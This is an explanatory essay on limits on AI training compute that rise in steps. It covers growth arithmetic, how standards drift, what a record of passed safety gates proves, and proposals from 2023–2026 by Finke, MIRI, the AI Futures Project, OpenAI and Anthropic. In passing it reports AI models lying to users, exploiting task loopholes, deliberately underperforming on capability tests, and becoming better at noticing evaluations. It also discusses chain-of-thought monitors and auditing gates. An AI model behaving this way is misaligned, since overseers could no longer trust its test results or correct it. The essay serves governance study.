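# Normalization and ratchet dynamics in staged escalation of AI training compute

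## How a limit raised in steps can return to race pace

Developers of the most capable AI models use more compute to train them each year. Several AI governance proposals would cap this compute and raise the cap in steps, with a safety check before each step. Much of the appeal of this approach, called staged escalation, is that it sits between a permanent halt and no limit at all. The worry is that, over several years, models keep passing their checks, people come to count on the next pass, the steps get larger or come sooner, and training compute ends up growing about as fast as it would have without a cap. Limits in other fields, from spaceflight to whaling, have also loosened over time. A limit can loosen because people learn that the danger was smaller than they feared, or because somebody wants the limit out of the way.

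### What the limit measures

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. One NVIDIA A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends in AI, was for xAI's Grok 4. It used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single A100 about 50,000 years.

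Compute makes a convenient limit for mostly practical reasons. It is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. An outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Using less compute generally produces a weaker model, so a developer gains little by cutting it to stay under the limit. And since large runs are expensive, a high limit doesn't affect small firms and universities. But the limit is useful only if compute is also related to risk. Heim and Koessler argue that it is, through a chain of correlations: more compute lowers a model's error in training, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each correlation is loose, and they call the result a "very crude proxy".

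Other sources are also lukewarm about compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives ease of use as the main reason laws rely on them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adopts FLOP thresholds but states a preference for limits on what the trained system can do.

The loose link between compute and capability matters for any plan that raises the limit in doublings. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) accepts from the outset that even a compute cap below the size of today's runs would not pause AI progress.

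A cap also puts more weight on training compute than most existing law does. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a potential systemic risk, and its developer must test it and report on it but may still train it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds as this kind of filter and argues against basing high-stakes decisions directly on them. A stepwise scheme can therefore use a FLOP figure to limit the size of the next run, but the decision to allow that run needs other grounds, such as tests of the current model or progress in safety research.

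In this scheme, a cap limits the compute of any training run. At each gate, a gatekeeper (a regulator, a treaty body, or the company itself) reviews the evidence and allows, delays or refuses the next step. If the gatekeeper allows it, the cap rises by a fixed factor, called the step size. The time between steps is the interval. Finke describes the same design for a treaty, with "a series of gradual increases", and uses the term "relaxation condition" for whatever must be true before the limit rises.

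### Pace and level

Step size and interval together fix how fast the cap rises. For a step size *s* and an interval of *T* months, and assuming every gate opens on time,

yearly growth = s^(12/T)

A limit that doubles every 12 months grows 2× a year, while one that doubles every 6 months grows 2^2, or 4×. Halving the interval between steps squares the yearly growth factor, which is easy to miss in a negotiation because the size of each step stays the same.

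The natural comparison for a limit raised in steps is race pace, the rate at which developers would increase training compute if there were no limit. Nobody can observe race pace once a limit exists, so the recent trend has to stand in for it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

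Suppose a plan doubles the cap once a year. After the first gate goes well, the parties keep the doubling in year two but move the gates to every 6 months. In year three they keep the 6-month gates and raise the step to 2.5×. In the table, starting compute equals 1.

| Year | Terms in force | Growth in the year | Level at year's end | Level under the original plan | Level at race pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
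| 1 | 2× every 12 months | 2× | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2× every 6 months | 4× | 8 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 2.5× every 6 months | 6.25× | 50 | 8 | 125 |

Neither change looks dramatic by itself, but by year three the cap is rising faster than the trend the scheme was meant to slow, and compute has grown 50× instead of the 8× the plan allowed.

The level of the cap, however, is still well below where an unlimited race would be after 36 months, at 50× rather than 125×. An unlimited race growing at 5× a year reaches 50× after about 29 months, so the revised scheme is about 7 months behind it. The original plan would have been about 20 months behind. The parties gained nearly all of the 7 months in the first year, despite two further years of gates. If the year-three terms stay in force, the cap will catch up with the race-pace level in a little over four more years. Defenders of the scheme can truthfully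 cite the level and critics the pace, so it helps to check which measure a claim uses.

A scheme can return to race pace without any change to its terms if the race slows down. Epoch AI estimates race pace at 5× a year, with a range of 4× to 6×, and its longer series, covering AI models since 2010, shows 4.4×. Growth has also been uneven. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described how GPT-5 broke a run of releases in which each GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks that an end to that trend could slow growth after 2027. The leading companies have also been taking a rising share of the world's AI chips, and once that share stops rising, Epoch AI expects their growth to follow chip production more closely. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter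 is growing at about 2.5× a year. If race pace fell to that rate, three years without a limit would multiply compute by about 16, and a cap that had risen 50× would not restrain anyone.

If the gatekeeper refuses a share *r* of requests and each refusal delays the next step by one interval, long-run growth falls to s^((1−r)·12/T) a year. Under the year-three terms, the gatekeeper would have to refuse about 62% of requests to bring growth back to the planned 2×. If it approves nearly every request, growth depends almost entirely on the step size and the interval.

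### How the terms come loose

Expectations rise first because of construction schedules. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A company that hopes to use a higher cap in two years must therefore start building now, which is two gates early if gates are 12 months apart and four gates early if they are 6 months apart. Each gate passed makes it look safer to build before the next approval. By the time the gatekeeper judges the later gates, the company has spent the money, and a refusal would leave the buildings idle. Finke sees a similar problem with agreements that expire on a fixed date, because developers who are confident of the expiry can use the wait to prepare for a larger effort afterwards.

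Idle capacity can also help a limit return to race pace. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a lab slowing down for safety, assumes that the lab's stock of chips keeps doubling every 6 months while it waits. A lab that starts a year late can then retrace the full-speed research path with one eighth of its compute, instead of the half it would originally have needed. Gan welcomes this because the spare compute can go to safety research, but it can also go to a larger training run as soon as someone permits one.

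Refusals may be rare for other reasons. A refusal immediately hurts a company that will object, whereas the harm it prevents might never have happened. The company usually knows far more about its model than the gatekeeper does. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into meeting a condition for relaxing the limit, whatever the condition's purpose. A more innocent explanation is that developers who know the standard may wait to apply until they expect to pass, as most people do with a driving test. A refusal rate near zero therefore deserves a closer look, but it doesn't establish on its own that the gate is weak.

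The third part of the worry is that once a step has gone well, it becomes the baseline for discussing the next one. In the worked example, the proposal in year three is to go from 2× to 2.5×, a 25% increase. Nobody at that meeting has to defend going from 2× a year to 6.25× a year. The process is a ratchet because each loosening becomes the starting point for the next, and reversing one would strand whatever people had built on it.

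Rivalry between states can drive the same change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two countries whose stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier. In the illustrative calibration, the trailing country would need 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months after two years. Deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring, which after 18.9 months costs more than cooperation is worth. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and are not a forecast. But the trend is plausible, and it gives governments a motive to ask for a higher cap that is unrelated to whether models have become safer.

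The terms should still be open to change, because the people running such a scheme three years in will know more than the people who wrote its first version. Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little room to act on a changed assessment, and a treaty they violate will restrain them less than one they have agreed to loosen.

### Normalization of deviance, and a different ratchet

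The best-known account of how careful people let their standards slip is *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the loss of a space shuttle. She uses the term "normalization of deviance" to mean that a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable because nothing has gone wrong yet. The group reviews a sign of danger, decides that the risk is tolerable and goes ahead. When nothing bad happens, the accepted result becomes part of what the group regards as normal. At the next review, people compare the new sign with the last accepted one instead of the original standard.

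Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she had expected to find managers breaking rules but found an organisation that consistently followed its own procedures. Her later chapter, *System Effects*, explains why the warnings failed to register. Some were mixed, because a bad result would be followed by a better one that seemed to show the problem was fixed. Others looked too unusual to recur, or recurred so often that they came to look like proof that the machine was working as expected. Formal review did not break the pattern, because the senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their information and analysis. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone hiding anything.

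Raising the limit is the plan in a staged escalation, so a step taken on the agreed evidence is not normalization of deviance. The deviance would have to occur in the decision to approve a step. Suppose the rules require that a model show no sign of evading its overseers, a test finds a faint sign, and the gatekeeper approves the step anyway with a note on file. If the next model shows the same faint sign and the gatekeeper approves it on the strength of the earlier note, that is normalization. Someone who looked only at the compute figures would not notice it.

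Economists use "ratchet effect" for a different problem, which arises when this year's performance sets next year's target. Weitzman (1980) analysed this practice, nearly universal in economic planning, in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* recounts the classic Soviet case, in which a factory that met its plan got a higher target the following year, so its manager had a reason to hold back. With a compute cap, success loosens the limit, which the developer wants, so that reason to hold back is missing. The problem could return through the tests, though, because developers might avoid looking too good if a gatekeeper met every good safety result with a stricter test.

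### What passed gates prove

The revised scheme in the table has five steps in three years. If all five went ahead without a serious failure, people would be tempted to regard the sixth as routine.

If each step carries the same chance *p* of serious failure, independently of the others, the chance of five clean steps in a row is (1 − p)^5. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

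p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

If a danger had a 45% chance of occurring at each step, five steps in a row would still be clean about one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* operations without complications, the upper bound on the complication rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. For five steps the shortcut gives 60%, which is too high, so the exact formula is needed. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 clean steps, or nearly thirty years at two a year.

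The 45% is an upper bound on the risk given the record, and it would be wrong to treat it as the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such bounds can be counterproductive when people use them to make decisions, and recommends starting from whatever else is known about the risk. Someone who began by considering every value of *p* equally likely would, after five clean steps, estimate a one-in-seven chance of failure at the sixth. Someone with good independent reasons to think the steps safe would estimate a much lower chance, but most of their confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the five clean steps.

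All of this assumes that the risk stays the same from step to step. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a course in business statistics, gives the textbook conditions as independent events and a constant probability. Larger models may well violate the second. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use from what he calls step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In his calibration, three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the climb in capability. On that view, early gates are easy to pass because most of the hazard comes later. If the risk is 1% at the first step and doubles each time, to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, there is still a 72% chance that all five steps go well, but the sixth then carries a 32% risk. Risk could also fall from one gate to the next. Safety research accumulates in Gan's model, and a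 year of it cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. The record of passes can't show whether the risk is rising or falling overall.

There is a further difficulty. A gatekeeper usually sees test results, and a clean test is weaker evidence than a clean outcome. Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Let π be the probability, before testing, that a model is dangerous, and let *m* be the chance that the test misses a dangerous model. If safe models always pass, then

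P(dangerous, given a pass) = mπ / (mπ + 1 − π)

If π, the probability that a model is dangerous before testing, is 20%, passing a test that misses danger 10% of the time lowers that probability to 2.4%. Passing a test that misses danger 80% of the time lowers it only to 17%. A gate using the second test would reject just 4% of models and would pass five in a row about 82% of the time. The chance that at least one of those five was dangerous would be 60%. These inputs are invented, as nobody seems to have published a measured miss rate for the safety tests a real gate would use.

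One episode suggests that safety tests often miss problems. Finke describes an AI system whose developers paid testers to break its safeguards. In 3,000 hours of combined testing, no tester got harmful output on all ten test cases, though they succeeded on many individual ones. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke all ten within 5 days. A gatekeeper who met between the two exercises would have had a result that was honest and expensive but misleading. Finke also treats an absence of AI incidents under a cap as only weak evidence that development without the cap would be safe.

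### Drift or justified relaxation

Loosening a limit because new evidence shows the risk is lower than assumed is justified relaxation, while loosening it without such evidence is drift. The new limit can be the same in both cases. In the worked example, the move to 6-month gates might have been reasonable if research in year two had shown the feared behaviour to be rare and easy to correct, but it would have been drift if it had been a response to an investor's complaint.

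Heim and Koessler give two kinds of reason for raising a compute threshold, though theirs is a threshold that triggers scrutiny. They would raise it if a better understanding of the models it covers showed that they pose limited risk. They also mention that as computing gets cheaper, more small developers cross a fixed threshold, which increases the burden of compliance and oversight. That may be a good reason to raise the threshold, but it is not evidence about danger. They also give a reason to lower it, which is that better algorithms make a training run of a given size produce a more capable model. If a limit only ever rises, the people who set it have presumably considered that argument and set it aside.

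The classification of an increase depends on what the decision-makers knew at the time and whether it bore on the risk. The requester's motive isn't enough to decide it, because people who ask for a higher limit nearly always stand to benefit and may still be right. The outcome isn't enough either, since a gatekeeper can approve a step without evidence and be lucky. Four questions help classify an increase, in AI and in other fields.

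- Who asked for the change, and who decided it? If the same body did both, or if the gatekeeper relied on the applicant for its money or its information, the decision needs more support from elsewhere.
- What new evidence about the danger had come in since the limit was last set? A longer run of passes counts for something, but, as the arithmetic above shows, for much less than people tend to assume.
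- Did any gate ever fail? A refusal shows that the test can detect something and that the gatekeeper will act on it, and it makes the passes around it more believable.
- Did the limit ever move back? Evidence about a poorly understood risk ought to bring some bad surprises along with the good ones, so a limit that has moved many times and always in the same direction was probably following something other than the evidence.

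## Proposals to raise limits on AI training in steps

The idea of a speed limit for AI goes back at least to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which floated an agreement to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to some yearly rate but did not specify one. Finke cites another 2023 proposal, Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing, in which developers agree that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others also stop work on similar models until it is safe to continue. OpenAI's agreement would limit the pace of progress without making it depend on test results, whereas coordinated pausing sets no limit until a model fails a test. Later proposals come closer to combining a pace limit with tests, but they disagree on what to limit. The candidates include training compute, a model's error in predicting text, the age of the AI models that help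 with research, and the risk itself.

### Conditions for raising a compute cap

Finke assumes a treaty between China and the NATO states that caps the compute of training runs. He looked for precedents for its relaxation conditions in arms control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None of the treaties he surveyed specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty, so people drafting an AI treaty would have little to copy. The exit clauses in these treaties mostly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

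Finke then grades seven kinds of condition on four criteria. Accuracy is whether the condition tracks the real risk, even when people with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. Verifiability is whether all parties can tell that the condition holds. Preservation of sovereignty is how free states remain to act on a changed assessment. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully. He gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least.

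| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the cap stays) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
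| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties specify the condition later | n/a | n/a | High | Medium |

These grades are one author's judgement, and some are debatable. For example, a record without incidents is graded medium for accuracy, although Finke himself calls it weak evidence and points out that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

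Finke rates only progress in preparedness high on accuracy. By preparedness he means safety research together with society's ability to cope with advanced AI, and it is hard to say how much is enough. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with the agreement and without it. But a government might weigh the risks differently from the council and resent being bound by its answer. The parties could instead set narrower tasks, such as building a capable model that withstands well-paid attackers, or one whose outputs researchers can fully explain. Finke doesn't think any of these would be enough alone.

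He himself recommends settling the conditions for relaxing the limits after the agreement begins. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions and propose them to the parties. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of year five, they could agree to a two-year extension or terminate the agreement.

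This makes year five the obvious time to renegotiate. An extension needs agreement, so a state that wants the cap gone could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend. Finke's withdrawal clause gives such a state more leverage, because a party could leave on 4 months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose 4 months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He includes the clause in case a country outside the treaty starts to catch up, and would drop it if no such country existed.

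### A halt with thresholds that can move

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI regards a halt as the only acceptable response to the risk of losing control of AI. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper threshold is about one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest known training run. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model from 2025, used roughly four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. To make the thresholds enforceable, the treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 high-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored facility.

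MIRI's researchers expect the halt to last until developers can safely build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks), which might take decades. Finke lists three of their conditions for ending it: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. All three are demanding, but a body that wanted to end the halt could interpret any of them generously.

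The thresholds themselves can change sooner. The MIRI draft allows changes during negotiations and after the agreement takes effect. The agreement is governed by an Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China as members and is kept small so that it can respond quickly. A small council can also loosen a limit quickly. Two governments whose companies want larger training runs could raise the threshold if they agreed with each other, without persuading anyone else.

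Algorithmic progress is also a reason to lower the threshold over time. The draft deals with it partly by restricting AI research as well as compute. MIRI's researchers also propose entering the agreement in stages, with restrictions that build up from today's situation to the full halt. These steps go in the opposite direction from the ones Finke describes.

### Plan A and its domestic version

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The new scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

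Plan A begins with a pause in which each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops training new models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Inspectors probably enforce the pause by checking that chips only run existing models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, auditors from each country watch the other's data centres, and more auditors at the chip factories follow new chips to the monitored sites. Each side can then be confident that it sees at least 98.5% of the other's chips.

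Training resumes under joint rules, and AI scales up rapidly in the early 2030s. The plan limits growth mainly by holding back new algorithms, so that most progress comes from added compute, which inspectors can count. In the mid-2030s, when models roughly match human geniuses, the two countries stop again to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They deploy millions of such models only later.

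The second pause is the hardest part of the plan to carry out. The United States and China would have to stop at a point they had agreed on years earlier, after a long period in which AI had transformed their economies and, if the plan was working, done no great harm. Companies and voters would have good reason to expect the expansion to continue. The two governments could also disagree about whether the models had reached the agreed level, which would give them an opening to renegotiate.

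The AI Futures Project's later *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options the United States could pursue alone, roughly in order of difficulty.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A looser version would require them to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, with the code and results of that research made public apart from approved exceptions. This leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, though the group assumes that what companies learn from the safety research will advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. The government would measure how fast capabilities were still advancing and adjust the percentages. A fixed percentage reduces the compute used for capabilities but not the rate at which it grows. If a company's total compute grows 2.5× in a year, the 5% it may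 use for capabilities also grows 2.5×. To slow that growth, the government would have to keep lowering the share allowed for capabilities.

Another option limits which models may help with AI research. The group's best guess is a rule that companies can use only models that finished training at least 9 months earlier. The limit moves forward as each model gets old enough, so nobody has to apply for or grant an increase. Any bargaining would be over the length of the 9-month wait. This leaves little room for standards to drift at individual gates, but it also means that a worrying test result would not automatically stop the next step.

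The group would most like to limit risk directly, if governments can do so competently. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much existential risk each company was creating, and the law would set a maximum. The group's example of a maximum is about 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk, the total would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group regards this as an enormous risk. It is highly uncertain about the true figures, and its example just supposes that assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies proceed at full speed.

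A company could move faster under this rule if it made a good case that doing so was safe, so the limit would loosen in response to evidence about danger. But the group would also let the government relax the maximum if China sped up. This response to competition could raise the permitted risk without any new evidence that the models were safe. The group would argue that American restraint achieves less if China builds the same systems first.

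### Limits tied to a model's predictions

In November 2026, proposals for stepped limits also came from the companies that would be subject to them. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for common limits based on how well a model predicts text. He published the company's own figures to start the discussion.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a text has *N* tokens, and the model gave probability *p₁* to the first token that actually appeared, *p₂* to the second, and so on. Then

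log-perplexity = −(log *p₁* + log *p₂* + … + log *p_N*) / *N*

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score zero. OpenAI measures the score on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). The scores in the table come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The percentages convert each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

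| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

The scores of the original ChatGPT and a system that solves problems mathematicians had been stuck on differ by only ten percentage points. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

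OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on a milestone they must reach before crossing it. A framework for further limits would follow. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

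Perplexity has one advantage over FLOP, which is that it reflects improvements from better algorithms. A developer who finds a better algorithm can get a better model from the same compute, and a compute cap would not detect the improvement. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this point in a personal comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

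On the other hand, the score covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. If so, a perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief raised this problem soon after the proposal came out.

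Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki himself on a further weakness. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can score below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. Near the floor, small improvements in the score go with large gains in intelligence. If the parties lower the limit from 0.76 to 0.70 and the floor is 0.50, the step removes 23% of the error that a better model could still remove. If the floor is 0.65, it removes 55%. Negotiators could therefore agree to steps that look equal, or even shrinking, while the jumps in capability get larger.

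Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much more intelligent than people superintelligence becomes, and to have developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They say the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models.

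The limits would change as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. In his accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman describes limits that "can increase over time" and mentions no case in which they would come down. Tying a limit to confidence is risky because confidence tends to rise after every uneventful step, even one that revealed little. A limit set relative to human ability could also rise without new evidence about safety, for example if better AI tools made people more capable. Altman and Brockman accept that applying the standards will take judgement, and leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

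### A waiting period set by law

The same day, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers must slow down enough to handle the coming period safely.

The main concern of Anthropic's CEO is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. He wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable one, Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait, and Anthropic has begun a 14-day version on its own.

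The waiting period sets a minimum time between model generations but doesn't limit how large an advance each one can be. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. If Congress compromised on 60 days instead of 90, the maximum pace would rise by half, and few people outside the field would notice. The AI Futures Project's 9-month rule is at least three times as strict as either.

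The wait alone is a weak check, since it ends unless someone intervenes. Gupta reports that another part of the outline would bar companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards, and that government-approved testing and outside audits could block the deployment of unsafe systems. How strict the scheme was would depend on how the law defined those standards and who could revise them. Putting the rules in a statute would at least make them harder to revise quietly than a company policy.

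### The argument for steps

Supporters of stepwise limits think developers learn things from each generation of models that they could not learn by waiting. If nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which level of compute, it seems sensible to advance a little, study the result and then decide. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and that the size of the risk depends on how they build it. More capable models can also help with safety work, so the AI Futures Project would rather spend extra time late in the process, when models are more useful and speed is more dangerous, than use it all at today's level.

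They also worry that companies and governments may keep acquiring chips during a long halt and could put all of them into training at once if it collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls this compute "dry tinder". At the recent growth rate of 2.5× a year, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would rise almost 100-fold in five years. The group's Plan A proposes to deter parties from breaking the agreement through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Releasing some of the compute at each step would leave less for a sudden jump, but it would also give everyone the larger models sooner.

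States may also be more likely to stay in an agreement that raises limits in steps. *AI 2040* includes a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S, as an alternative. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons for preferring Plan A: a permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment in world politics, and the longer it lasted, the greater the chance that a secret project would succeed. Finke sees a risk that states would violate a treaty that leaves them too little room, which is a further reason to offer a way out of the pause.

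The weakest part of this case is the assumption that states would comply with staged limits for longer than with a halt. No one has tried either with AI. Members of a staged agreement could look forward to higher limits, but they would also have a new decision to dispute at each step.

### The argument for a long halt

The MIRI draft rejects the idea that each generation teaches developers what they need to know about the next. It notes that developers have not solved even the easier versions of the problem. People can still trick current models into producing forbidden output, and the models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. The draft argues that much harder problems will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. On this view, passing earlier gates provides little evidence that it is safe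 to pass the gate to such systems, and the unpredictability that Pachocki describes is also a reason not to take the step at all.

Some supporters of low thresholds argue that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, while setting it too low would only mean forgoing some benefits. They think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Their position depends heavily on that estimate of the risk and on their belief that alignment is very difficult. Someone who thought the risk was a hundred times smaller, or that safety research needed access to stronger models, could accept the rest of the reasoning and still prefer raising the limit in steps.

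Both camps think the United States could not sustain a halt for long by itself. MIRI's researchers think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while the AI Futures Project estimates about a year. MIRI's researchers also admit that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist yet.

Some politicians also want to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A permanent ban needs no condition for relaxing it, so there is none for anyone to weaken gradually. Its opponents would have to repeal it, which they could do in a single vote.

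Some readers object that Plan A relies too much on controlling data centres. They argue that if researchers kept sharing ideas freely, one of them might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which inspectors would miss. Defenders reply that the plan does try to slow such discoveries, and that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Plan A calls for open research, while the critics would prefer penalties for spreading new findings. But if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could use it in secret and neither could check on the other.

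Another objection is that if idle chips make the end of a halt dangerous, the parties could destroy many of them at the start. Doing so would weaken one of the main arguments for steps, but it would be expensive, and a government that expected to need the chips later would resist it. One of the scenario's authors has conceded to readers that Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

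### Who expects the gates to weaken

The AI Futures Project discusses drift most directly. It expects companies to press risk assessors to conclude that their models are safe, and doubts that it would be easy to build an institution that withstands this pressure. It also expects companies to game capability measurements, for instance by making models underperform on tests. It therefore suggests starting with simpler limits on compute, though it considers a limit on risk better in principle. It is easier to catch an inspector who ignores a false compute figure than one who judges risk too leniently.

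Finke expects pressure both to relax the cap too early and to keep it after it has stopped being useful. He gives no step size or interval for his gradual increases, and does not consider how one increase might affect the argument over the next. His conditions could become a formality after several increases, even if they were applied strictly at first.

Pachocki raises a different problem. Free Press Journal reports that he expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the chance that a test misses a dangerous model would rise with each step. A gatekeeper could apply the same standard every time and still become more likely to approve a dangerous model. Pachocki's demand for new monitoring tools before the first limit is sensible, but developers would probably need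 newer tools for the next one.

Altman and Brockman do not say who would approve the steps or address pressure on the approver. Amodei's outline includes outside auditors and a role for government, but Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that it contains nothing about keeping the officials honest. Freedom Bunker quotes his worry that large AI companies, which can afford the most lawyers, would end up writing the rules. He was arguing against regulation, but his worry applies equally to regulation that starts strict and becomes lenient.

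The AI Futures Project also hopes that some restrictions will tighten over time. It recommends starting with a small compulsory share of compute for safety research, perhaps 5%, and raising it once auditors have learned how to enforce it. It also thinks that slowing down early would set a precedent that makes it easier to slow down again. That may be true for officials, who would get better at running gates, but companies would also get used to passing them.

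## What AI companies did when their own limits came into play, 2023–2026

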